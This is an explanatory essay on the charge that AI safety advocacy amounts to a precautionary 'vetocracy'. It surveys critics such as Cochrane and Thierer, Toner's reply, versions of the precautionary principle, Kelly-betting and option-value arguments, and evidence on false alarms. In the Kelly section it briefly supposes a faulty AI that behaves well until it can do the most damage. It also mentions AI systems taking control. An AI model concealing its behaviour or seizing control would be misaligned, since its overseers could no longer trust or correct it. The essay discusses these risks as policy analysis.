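# The charge that AI safety is a precautionary vetocracy, and the replies to it

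## What the critics charge and what they mean by vetocracy

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including large-scale misuse and the loss of human control over AI systems. Some people in the field want laws that make developers publish their safety plans and report accidents. Others want a government agency to approve each frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) before its release. Some go further and want companies or governments to slow the building of such models.

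Critics of AI safety, including economists, investors and free-market policy analysts, say rich countries struggle to build housing, power lines and nuclear reactors because too many officials, neighbours and litigants can say no. They think AI safety advocates would repeat this mistake by letting many bodies block a useful technology until someone proves it harmless, while nobody counts what the public loses in the meantime. They call this vetocracy, a term from a debate about American government that did not involve AI. Defenders answer that some losses are permanent, that most of their proposals would not block anything, and that reactors and apartment blocks are poor guides to AI.

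### Fukuyama's word

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama coined "vetocracy", which he described as "rule by veto" in a 2016 interview that Rinehart quotes in *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress* (2024). A veto point is a stage at which someone can stop a project or indefinitely delay it. A vetocracy is a system with so many veto points that little can get decided or built. In an essay for The American Interest, *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (2013), Fukuyama traced the condition to the checks and balances that once kept the American executive from growing too strong. As the parties drew apart, those checks let too many actors block any change of policy.

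His example, taken from the legal scholar Robert Kagan, is the harbour at Oakland, California. In the 1970s the port planned to dredge it for a new class of container ships. The Army Corps of Engineers, the Environmental Protection Agency, two federal wildlife and fisheries services and their state counterparts all had to agree, and opponents challenged one plan after another for disposing of the toxic mud in court. The port did not have a final plan until 1994, by which time the cost was many times the first estimates.

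Fukuyama thought the trouble lay in how Americans regulate, and he did not conclude that government should simply regulate less. Congress created new agencies, withheld the authority they needed, and left enforcement to anyone with standing to sue. Private enforcement cases rose from fewer than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to more than 22,000 a year by the late 1990s. He wanted a stronger executive that could reach a decision. On that view, a government that cannot pass an AI law suffers from vetocracy just as one that cannot dredge a harbour does, and a single competent licensing office with a firm deadline might be an improvement.

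Critics of technology regulation mostly use "vetocracy" to describe public procedures that obstruct private projects. Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, openly extends the term to drug regulators, environmental agencies and city planners. One of his cases is a San Francisco restaurant that used a public review process to keep a falafel shop from opening nearby. He limits the term to points at which somebody can stop a project entirely, and writes that people should judge rules that regulate conduct separately, on their merits. By that test, a law that forbids an AI developer to release a model until an official approves it creates a veto point, but a law that requires the developer to publish its test results does not.

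### Who is blocking data centres

Data centres, the warehouses of servers on which AI models run, show how a veto point works. A company that wants to build one usually needs the local government to rezone the land and issue a building permit, and some states also require environmental permits. It typically needs no federal permit, as Hunter notes in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (2026). The city or county council is therefore a veto point, and hundreds of councils used their veto in 2026.

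The council of Edmond, Oklahoma, for instance, voted 5–0 in November to extend its moratorium to the end of June 2027, Greenwood reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026). Until then the city will not accept rezoning or building-permit applications for data centres, so the council never has to reject a project on its merits.

Hunter cites a research lab affiliated with the University of Virginia that found more than 300 local moratoria in force across 45 states in early November. The lab recorded councils passing 73 in June, 66 in July, 57 in August and 28 in September. *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) gives a higher count for October, which includes outright bans. New York went furthest among the states. In July its governor paused state environmental permits for data centres able to draw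 50 megawatts or more, until a state department finishes a study of their effects. The governor expects the study to take about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) found that most of the local measures are pauses while officials write standards, though the resulting patchwork of rules adds time and expense to projects. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) suggests they are unlikely to slow projects already under way nationally. Even so, the measures are close to what the critics of vetocracy describe. Boise, Idaho, for example, adopted its moratorium when it had no pending application for a very large data centre.

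Most of the people casting these vetoes, however, are not AI safety advocates. Brookings lists electricity rates, water, pollution and distrust of large technology companies among the main motives, and finds that the opposition crosses party lines. *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), a guide from Local Progress, whose members include local elected officials, explains how to stop or slow data centres through the permit process. Its arguments are about corporate power, utility bills, pollution and tax breaks. By Greenwood's account, Americans decided 47 ballot measures on data centres in November's elections and earlier local votes, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control.

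One prominent exception is the proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a national moratorium on AI data centres until Congress enacts safeguards. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, Ocasio-Cortez justified it partly by "the existential harm AI poses to our society". The bill has gained little support in Congress. Some local opponents of data centres also worry about AI taking jobs, so alarm about the technology may contribute to the opposition. But the moratoria are much better evidence for the critics' general picture of American institutions than for their claim about AI safety.

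### A scale with two ends

A veto can also be worth having, as Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in a 2021 essay. He described a political axis with vetocracy at one end and "bulldozer" at the other. Towards the bulldozer end, a single actor can do something important, risky and disruptive without asking anyone, while towards the vetocracy end the same actor needs the agreement of many parties, any of whom can refuse.

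A state that clears a neighbourhood for a motorway and a company that upends an industry before the law catches up are both bulldozers, so the axis does not match the usual political ones. Buterin thought each end had its place. He suggested that institutions everyone depends on should be hard to change, partly because their stability lets people attempt bold things on top of them. In his own field, he thought the base layer of a blockchain should sit near the vetocracy end, while the applications people build on it should have more freedom. Calling an AI rule vetocratic therefore does not settle whether the thing it protects needs protecting.

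### Permissionless innovation and the case against steering

The critics' preferred default is permissionless innovation, under which anyone may try a new technology without approval and the law deals with harms as they appear. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst now at the R Street Institute, gave the idea its best-known statement in a 2014 book of that title. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* quotes his description of the opposing mindset, in which "fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios" guides policy at every turn. Thierer argues against the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for action against a possible serious harm before anyone has proved it.

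His doctrine, as R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises it, is that experimentation should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. Much of the dispute about AI is about whether its worst risks fit that exception. Safety advocates would say that by the time a threat is both concrete and near, it may be too late to prevent it.

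The fiercest moral argument came from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 that slowing AI leads to deaths that AI would have prevented, and that the people who slow it are responsible for those deaths. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* names him among the supporters of effective accelerationism, an online movement that formed in 2022 with AI safety as one of its chief adversaries. The movement's founders say they support work on aligning AI with human welfare but object to fear as the main guide to innovation.

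The most recent version of the charge came from the economist John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution. On 13 July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released *We Must Act Now* (2026), a four-sentence statement signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. It warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did. It names large-scale job losses as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity, and calls on policymakers, economists and technology leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people. The list soon approached 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), and ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen, a champion of faster growth.

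Cochrane replied on X that policymakers were being told to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He said he was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and that the "ones who 'steered' nuclear power destroyed it".

Cochrane made the argument at greater length on a Cato Institute podcast soon afterwards. Economists are supposed to identify a market failure, show that a rule would fix it, and ask how the regulator might fail, but in his view the signatories had done none of this. When the host asked about a regulator that must approve AI models before release, Cochrane predicted censorship. He argued that because a chatbot passes knowledge from some people to others, an official who must approve it in advance will begin by asking it politically awkward questions. He said governments usually slow down new technology to protect somebody's existing income, and he expected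 them to do the same with AI.

Parts of this criticism don't apply to AI safety. The main risk in the statement is unemployment, and it proposes no veto. Noahpinion, in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, also complained that the statement was vague and contained little. But Cochrane was right that some signatories want a good deal of steering. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, answered him by calling for a "redirection" of the industry away from artificial general intelligence, which Acemoglu regards as a plan for displacing people from meaningful work.

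The demand to show a market failure is easier to meet for catastrophic risk than for jobs. If a developer's model helps someone start an epidemic, strangers suffer most of the harm, and no company is rich enough to compensate them. Economists call such harm an externality, a standard reason to regulate. Cochrane's harder challenge is to show that a given rule would reduce the risk without doing more damage than it prevents.

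### Five claims inside the charge

The critics make five claims: regulators cannot foresee harms, rules stay in force after the reasons for them are gone, incumbents capture the rules, the benefits lost to delay are invisible, and AI safety advocates want rules of this kind. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others.

The historical record largely supports the critics' doubts about foresight. In an earlier essay, Cochrane asked when regulators or experts had ever correctly predicted the social effects of a new technology and, in the Hoover Institution's summary, argued that most regulation comes with experience. Dickinson, a law professor, draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that good detailed rules require scattered, local knowledge that legislators lack and often cannot get. Dickinson would leave most new harms to general law on fraud, negligence and contract,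 which judges adapt case by case.

But ignorance alone does not favour either side, because nobody can promise that a technology's harms will be small if its effects are unpredictable. Cochrane told the Cato Institute that AI's "unknown unknowns" worried him more than cyberattacks, but he concluded that governments can react in real time. That works if harms arrive slowly enough to notice and can still be repaired. Anton Korinek, one of the statement's organisers, thinks they may arrive too fast. He said in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's release that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, and that AI may allow only a few years. The two economists disagree more about how much time there will be to learn from mistakes than about how competent regulators are.

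Critics who claim that rules outlive their reasons usually cite the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970 and requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. Pethokoukis, in *The negative feedback loop that could “doom” AI*, argues that the act's drawbacks were plain almost from the beginning and that half a century later Washington is still making only small reforms. He contrasts the act with Washington's light regulation of the internet in the 1990s, and quotes Thierer's remark that the United States has no "Federal Computer Commission". Dickinson argues that rules persist because writing one now involves so many procedures that agencies avoid revising those they already have.

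One of Pethokoukis's examples supports his point poorly. He blames the environmental review law for delaying the Tellico Dam in Tennessee because of a small fish, the snail darter, but the Supreme Court ruling that halted the dam in 1978 rested on the Endangered Species Act. The review law requires agencies to study and disclose a project's effects, and gives nobody the power to refuse the project because of what the study finds. It still led to long delays because opponents could sue over the quality of the study. A disclosure law for AI could likewise delay a project if opponents can sue over the disclosures and a judge can halt the project during the case.

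Capture is the claim that the regulated industry ends up writing the rules for its own benefit. Cochrane suspects this of the AI companies whose staff signed the statement, since a firm that has spent billions of dollars on a model does not want a newcomer to undercut it. Pethokoukis takes a similar argument from the law professor Eric Goldman, who describes a loop in which compliance costs drive out small firms, the survivors grow more powerful, and their power becomes a reason for further regulation. Dickinson gives a small example of the first step, the social network Bluesky, which stopped operating in Mississippi when the state required platforms to verify users' ages. One can check the claim of capture by looking at whether the largest developers lobbied for a rule and whether the rule spares small ones.

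The charge has emotional weight because lost benefits are invisible. Patients who would have lived had a treatment arrived sooner do not know who they are and cannot complain. Cochrane mentions Europe's generation without genetically modified crops and the resistance to vitamin-enriched rice in poor countries. He also blames "vague fears" for the lost decades of nuclear power. The argument is sound but incomplete, because people whom a rule saves from an accident do not know who they are either. A fair comparison needs an estimate of both groups, and each side in the AI debate has been slow to estimate the group that weakens its case.

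There is evidence for the remaining claim, about what AI safety advocates want. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they would not, governments should "institute a moratorium", as quoted in The New Atlantis. This was a request for a veto. Someone inside the field has given the most candid answer to whether the letter represents the field as a whole.

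### Toner's reply

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) rejects two common descriptions of AI safety advocates, that they are anti-technology and that they avoid all risk. Toner describes acquaintances in the field as early adopters of technology who admire the Industrial Revolution. Toner adds that many come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation, and are comfortable with bets that have a small chance of a huge payoff. These claims draw on people Toner knows, so critics need not accept them as true of safety advocates in general.

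The concession uses a contrast from *The Future and Its Enemies*, a 1998 book by the journalist Virginia Postrel, who divides people by their attitude to an open future. Dynamists want "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition" and accept the mess it brings. Stasists want stability and control, with detailed rules for each new situation and boards that require people to justify new ideas. The division crosses party lines. In the trade debates of the 1990s, nationalists on the right and social justice campaigners on the left were both stasists.

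Toner finds a strong stasist streak in AI safety, but does not think the field is inherently stasist. The clearest case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and supposes that one of them is black and destroys civilisation. He concludes that a general defence against such inventions would need real-time surveillance of the whole world. Toner objects that people who focus on this scenario neglect how bad such surveillance would be in a world without black balls. Toner also argues that many dangerous technologies are shades of grey, with risks that depend on how society handles them.

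Other examples are closer to ordinary policy. Many people in AI safety long assumed that having fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one, would be better because they could coordinate more easily. Some would prevent misuse by letting only a few organisations or people control powerful models. For some months in 2023, those most concerned with existential risk favoured licensing frontier models, though participants in workshops Toner helped organise that August judged it infeasible at the time. Toner also dislikes the habit of asking people for their "theory of victory", because it treats the future as a contest with one correct ending.

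Toner sorts the remaining proposals using Postrel's tests for a dynamist rule. Such rules let people act on their own knowledge, and apply to simple units that people can combine in many ways. They allow lasting and enforceable commitments, protect criticism and competition, and let narrower sets of rules compete inside a common framework. Transparency requirements do well on these tests because they give outsiders information without telling them what to do with it. Protections for whistleblowers, a market in independent audits, and building technologies that defend against the dangers of other technologies also do well. Toner counts openly released models as a benefit to decentralised research, but wants some "precautionary friction" before the release of the most capable ones.

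Toner disagrees with the critics mainly about what threatens a dynamic future. If AI systems take control, or a few people use AI to take and keep power, experiment and competition end for everyone else. An economy full of invention would not be dynamic in Toner's sense if humans decided nothing in it. The same reasoning is also an argument against a safety regime that prevents catastrophe by concentrating power. Toner admits to having no finished solution, and asks readers to criticise bad remedies without denying the problems those remedies address.

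Postrel describes stasis as central control. Vetocracy is closer to the opposite, since many people can block action and nobody directs it. A single world AI project under strict surveillance would be thoroughly stasist, but it would fall at the bulldozer end of Buterin's axis from bulldozer to vetocracy. Three hundred local moratoria make a vetocracy with no central plan. Critics who accuse AI safety of both faults may be right about particular proposals, but the two need different remedies. Deadlines and limits on lawsuits help when too many people hold vetoes, but they don't restrain a single authority with too much power.

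### Five questions for each case

The general argument needs cases to go much further. Nuclear power, drug approval, driverless cars and the recent AI laws and proposals differ in ways that the word "precaution" obscures, and five questions show those differences.

1. Who can say no? The answer should include courts, local governments and anyone with standing to sue, along with the agency named in the law, and it should record whether a deadline binds them.
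2. Who bears the burden of proof? A developer may have to show that its product is safe, or a regulator may have to show that it is dangerous. When the evidence is thin, whoever bears the burden usually loses.
3. What did delay cost? This means the benefits, including lives, lost because a technology arrived later than it would have without the rule. Delay that came from technical trouble or lack of money does not count.
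4. What harm did the rule avert? A quiet record may mean that the rule worked or that the danger was small, so the estimate needs some comparison with places or periods that lacked the rule.
5. Could anyone have reversed a mistake? A regulator can withdraw a drug, though not from the patients it has already harmed, and nobody can recall a model once strangers have copied its weights, the numbers that make it work. Refusals can harden too: an industry that stops building for twenty years loses the engineers who knew how.

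## The precautionary principle and irreversible loss

The defence of AI safety depends mostly on the last of those questions, whether anyone could reverse a mistake. Trial and error is a poor plan if one of the possible errors is permanent. The precautionary principle grew out of this worry, but people use the name for several rules with very different demands, and critics usually attack the most demanding one.

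### Weak and strong versions

The mildest well-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", it bars governments from citing "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" that protect the environment. It does not require any government to ban anything, and it leaves out measures that cost more than they are worth.

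In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists went much further at a meeting convened by SEHN, an American environmental network. Their statement, which appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), drops the words "serious or irreversible" and does not mention cost. It calls for precaution whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. It puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". SEHN explained that those responsible for an activity must vouch that it is harmless. Critics of AI safety have this strong version in mind. No AI developer could satisfy it, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will do no harm when millions of people use it.

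The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes a middle course. It says officials should fit a measure to the level of protection they want, treat similar cases alike and review the measure as new evidence arrives. They should also examine "the potential benefits and costs of action or lack of action", as quoted in EMFs.info's *Extracts from the Summary of the EU Communication on the precautionary principle*. In Europe, consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, regulators acting on the principle may ask a producer to prove that a product is not dangerous in a particular case, but they cannot require this for every product.

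The precautionary principle has no generally accepted definition. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reported that most experts agree it does not call for bans or a reversed burden of proof. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), which urges governments to build the capacity to regulate AI before they need it, notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI invokes the cost-benefit version of the principle.

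### Sunstein's objection and Gardiner's answer

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong version in a 2003 article, "Beyond the Precautionary Principle". He argued that regulation carries risks too, so a rule against taking unproven risks forbids regulation along with everything else. Suppose a health ministry wants to ban a new drug because it may damage the liver. The ban also threatens human health, because some patients may die without the drug, and the ministry cannot prove otherwise. If the Wingspread rule applies to both choices, the ministry can neither allow the drug nor ban it.

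A defender can reply that only making or releasing something counts as an "activity", so a ban does not. This avoids the contradiction, but the rule then counts deaths caused by a harmful drug and ignores those that an unavailable drug would have prevented. Sunstein thought people overlook this problem because they focus on new and vivid risks and give less thought to the risks of a ban.

The economist James Broughel applies the objection to AI in *Rules for Robots*. His example of harmful precaution is golden rice, the vitamin-enriched crop that Cochrane also mentions. He cites estimates that European-style regulation of genetically modified crops delayed the rice by up to ten years and led to many deaths in poor countries. A rule that stifled medical uses of AI could do similar damage.

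Sunstein's objection does not apply to the weaker versions. The Rio principle avoids it by requiring little of governments. They should not wait for certainty, but they still decide when a measure is worth its cost. The Commission's version avoids it by counting the costs of both acting and failing to act, which makes it close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with more room to act on incomplete evidence and a duty to review the decision later. Neither version supports the claim that precaution means blocking a technology until someone proves it harmless.

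The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to keep something stronger in a 2006 paper, "A Core Precautionary Principle". He started from maximin, a rule that compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general guide to life this is absurd, since anyone who followed it would never cross a road. Gardiner therefore confined it to decisions that meet three conditions, which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

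1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.

Gardiner added that only realistic outcomes count, so that nobody can trigger the rule by inventing a disaster.

Advanced AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Nobody has reliable odds for a loss of human control, and human extinction is plainly unacceptable. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because a patient with a fatal disease that AI might help cure cares a great deal about them. A delay of a few months meets it more easily than a permanent ban, because it gives up less. Maximin also needs a cautious option whose worst case is acceptable. If a world without advanced AI could end in nuclear war or an engineered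 pandemic, no option has an acceptable worst case, and the rule is less help in choosing.

### The Kelly argument

Gardiner's conditions are unlikely to persuade someone who thinks precaution has mostly done harm. The blogger Scott Alexander largely holds that view but still worries about AI. In his 2023 Astral Codex Ten essay *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, he agrees with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that the campaign against nuclear power was a terrible mistake. He adds that ethics boards have held back medical research and that planning reviews have made housing scarce. He then uses a rule from gambling to explain why AI could still be an exception.

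A gambler starts with $1,000 and may bet once a day on a coin flip. A correct guess wins an amount equal to the stake and a wrong guess loses it. The gambler is slightly psychic and guesses right 75 percent of the time, so every dollar bet becomes $1.50 on average. Staking everything each day gives the highest average, about $7,600 after five flips. But one wrong guess loses everything, so the gambler has a 24 percent chance (0.75⁵) of ending up with $32,000 and a 76 percent chance of ending up with nothing.

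The Kelly rule, named after the physicist John Kelly, gives the stake that makes a fortune grow fastest over a long run of bets. If each bet pays even money, *p* is the chance of winning and *f* is the share of the fortune staked, a win multiplies the fortune by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over many bets, the typical growth factor per bet is therefore (1 + *f*)^*p* × (1 − *f*)^(1 − *p*), which is highest when *f* = 2*p* − 1. With *p* at 0.75, the best stake is half the fortune, and the fortune typically grows by about 14 percent per bet (1.5^0.75 × 0.5^0.25 ≈ 1.14).

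| Share staked each time | Average gain per flip | Typical growth per flip | $1,000 after 50 flips at the typical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% | $9,600 |
| 50% | 25% | 14% | $693,000 |
| 90% | 45% | −9% | $9 |
| 100% | 50% | ruin | $0 |

The average fortune keeps rising with the stake because a few extremely lucky gamblers pull it up. Even without staking everything, a gambler who bets more than about 84 percent of their fortune on each flip will typically see it shrink.

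Alexander argues that nobody should bet everything at once, even at excellent odds. He thinks science and technology are excellent bets, and that nearly all of them risk far less than everything. Leaded petrol, thalidomide and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer were bad losses, but society mostly recovered and went on inventing. More nuclear power might have led to one or two more accidents like Chernobyl, but he considers that a small harm compared with the tens of thousands of deaths that fossil-fuel pollution causes each year.

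A technology that could destroy the world, however, puts everything at risk. If people tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with even odds of going badly, the world would probably still prosper despite some accidents. If each failure would kill everyone, the chance of surviving all ten attempts would be one in 1,024. Alexander chose even odds for illustration, but smaller risks also add up. Ten independent 5 percent chances of ruin combine to a chance of about 40 percent.

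### Objections to the bet

The Kelly formula does not fully support Alexander's argument. Its best stake is below 100 percent whenever there is any chance of losing, so a strict Kelly gambler would refuse to stake everything even at odds of a billion to one. But Alexander says that one should sometimes take such risks, noting that the first vaccination had some minute chance of creating a pathogen that killed everybody. The size of the probability therefore matters, and the Kelly rule provides no threshold below which the risk is acceptable.

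Some readers of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the Kelly rule assumes the bettor values money on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same and losing everything is infinitely bad. Someone who valued every extra dollar equally would stake everything each time. Whether the end of civilisation is infinitely bad or just extremely bad is an ethical question that a betting formula can't settle.

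Another reader argued that refusing a technology is the 100 percent bet, because only development comes in degrees. A permanent refusal would be an enormous loss, and Alexander himself calls a future in which nobody ever tries to build AI "pretty depressing". But a society that declines to build something this decade can often build it in the next. The people who die in the meantime are lost as permanently as the victims of any accident, so a defender of delay still has to count them.

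The point about degrees is stronger. One reader interprets the Kelly rule as advice to do some AI research, see how it goes, and do more if it goes well. This is good advice if small failures give warning of large ones. Alexander fears that they may not, because a faulty AI might behave well until it could do the most damage, by which time millions of copies might be running. The disagreement is partly over an engineering question, whether small-scale tests can show how a system will behave when it has more power.

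AI might also prevent other disasters. Winter and Bullock suggest that powerful systems in the right hands could avert a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that a richer society may spend more on protecting itself. They also doubt that restraint in democracies would lower the danger if authoritarian states carried on. The strength of this objection depends on the size of the risks. Suppose other causes have a 10 percent chance of destroying civilisation each century, and AI would remove that risk completely. A ten-year delay would then lower the chance of survival by about one percentage point. Judged on survival alone, the delay is worthwhile if ten years of safety work would cut AI's own risk by more than that.

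### Pascal's mugging and Bengio's reply

If extinction is infinitely bad, even the smallest chance of it outweighs every ordinary benefit. Bostrom showed where such reasoning leads in a 2009 short story. An unarmed mugger promises Pascal a much larger reward the next day if he hands over his wallet. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a minute chance of it seems worth more than the wallet.

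Broughel uses Bostrom's title, "Pascal's mugging", for the argument that any cost is justified if it reduces even the remotest chance of human extinction. A government that accepted this argument could bankrupt itself over dangers that do not exist. Broughel instead asks for evidence that the problem is real and proof that the remedy would work. He accepts strict oversight where a risk is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, as with software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

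His case for a general presumption against prevention is less convincing. He compares prevention with "resilience", which relies on markets to make society rich enough to cope, across eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of activities). Resilience is better in four scenarios, and either strategy could be better in the rest. But in two of the four that favor resilience, the technology is impossible or harmless, and in the other two no policy can achieve the desired result. Counting scenarios also doesn't show which of them is likely.

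In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio answers that the probability of catastrophe is not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction at 5 percent. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, which would weigh heavily in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, so his argument does not depend on infinite losses. The survey records intuitions, however, and skill at building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects. Bengio agrees that policy cannot rest on such figures alone, but thinks they are an important signal.

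The mugging problem can return when someone proposes a particular law, because the case for that law depends on how much it would reduce the risk. Cutting the chance of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point would save 80,000 lives in expectation, so almost any reasonable burden looks justified. Yet nobody could measure so small an effect, or even be sure that the law would not make things slightly worse. Bengio's reply justifies attention to the danger, but supporters of a particular remedy still need evidence that it works.

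Bengio's larger argument is that anyone who says there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence, because nobody knows how to make AI that surpasses human experts at nearly every mental task behave as its developers intend. He thinks the benefits could be immense if people learn to control such systems and to stop one another from abusing them. Until then, he would slow AI development, invest in safety research and accept getting a cure for cancer "a bit later".

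Delaying a cure for cancer could lead to many deaths. Cancer kills about ten million people a year worldwide, and Bengio does not estimate how long the delay would be. Ten million is about an eighth of one percent of humanity, so a year's delay would save more lives in expectation than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. A full account would add everything else that AI might have provided that year, so the reduction in risk would have to be larger. Bengio and those who want to accelerate AI disagree largely about whether an extra year would reduce the risk that much.

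### How often precaution is a false alarm

Critics of precaution often cite lists of scares that came to nothing. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, examined 88 alleged cases of needless regulation and confirmed only four. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a small number of works, several of them by critics of regulation.

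A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against an activity's suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence that the activity did not pose it. The four that qualified were the American mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiating food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease struck as hard as it had the year before. The costs were mainly economic, though the flu vaccinations led to some deaths.

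About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, including acid rain. The evidence on another third remained unsettled, including mobile phones, because researchers knew too little about the effects of more than ten years' use. Most of the remaining cases were either scares that regulators never acted on, such as the supposed link between the measles vaccine and autism, or cases in which critics had considered only one of several risks. Hansen and Tickner put nuclear power in the last group because opponents of nuclear power had also worried about cost and radioactive waste.

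The result shows that many of the critics' examples were careless, but it does not show that excessive precaution is rare. The 88 cases were complaints from critics, and the error rate of precautionary rules can't be calculated from a list of complaints. The study's definition of a false alarm also leaves out much of what critics object to. Under that definition, a ruinously expensive rule against a small but real danger is not a false alarm.

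A case can stay unsettled indefinitely if a ban prevents people from gathering the evidence that would show the ban to be needless. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they publish their criteria so that others can try. Tickner was one of the 32 participants at Wingspread, so a second opinion would be useful, though his participation is no reason to dismiss the findings.

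### Regulators who overestimate catastrophe

A false alarm could do much more harm with AI, because it might hold back a technology with uses across the whole economy. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) considers a regulator who bans or delays AI because they greatly overestimate the probability or severity of a catastrophe. The paper calls this "hyperanxiety".

They start from the opposite error, an estimate of expected loss that is too low because it counts only disasters that have already happened. Analysts estimate the expected loss from a type of disaster by multiplying how often it happens by its average damage. To correct the estimate, someone has to imagine new disasters, but a single frightening story can then push it past the point at which the regulator steps in.

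Carpenter and colleagues would therefore have one team write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. They borrow the idea from an American terrorism insurance programme, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Underwriters should find it easier to call a scenario improbable if they did not write it.

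The proposal works only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. In the paper's model, underwriters who share the writers' alarm can make matters worse, and an analyst who ignored the scenario would avoid the mistake. Insurers also normally learn from past claims, and there are none for an AI takeover. Carpenter and colleagues offer a mathematical model but no trial of the method. Even so, separating the two jobs would be a cheap way for any agency that has to judge catastrophic risk to guard against both complacency and panic.

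### The value of waiting

When a decision is permanent and better information is on the way, waiting has a value of its own. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for the development of wild land. An owner who leaves a forest standing can still clear it later, but one who clears it cannot bring it back after learning that it was worth more. A cost-benefit analysis that ignores this will favour development too often, even if the person deciding is not averse to risk.

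To apply the argument to AI, suppose a company can publish a model's weights today, or keep the model on its own servers for a year while outsiders test it. The model has a 90 percent chance of being safe, in which case publishing it brings 100 units of benefit, and a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it does 600 units of harm. Publishing today is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30 units on average, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test. Waiting a year reduces the benefit to 80 units. But if the tests reveal whether the model is dangerous, the company will publish it only if it is safe, and the average rises to 0.9 × 80 = 72 units.

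The extra value comes from avoiding a release that the company could not take back. Bengio points out that developers cannot repair an open model after release when someone discovers a new weakness. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can change it or switch it off, so it gives up much less by releasing early. The case for waiting is therefore a good deal stronger for open weights than for a chatbot. Economists have since used similar reasoning to model how fast society should adopt AI.

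But critics argue that rules outlast their reasons, which can make them as hard to take back as releases. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, a chartered engineer who blogs as prof serious (2026) adds that engineers build a young technology around the rules of the day. Changing a rule may later be easier than undoing its effects on the designs.

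In the example, even if a one-year pause could become permanent and the benefits never arrive, waiting remains the better choice until the chance of that reaches about 58 percent. If publication could do less harm, a much lower chance would make publishing immediately the better choice. Critics can also use Arrow and Fisher's reasoning to argue that governments should wait before they regulate. Which side the reasoning favours depends on whether the release or the rule would be harder to undo.

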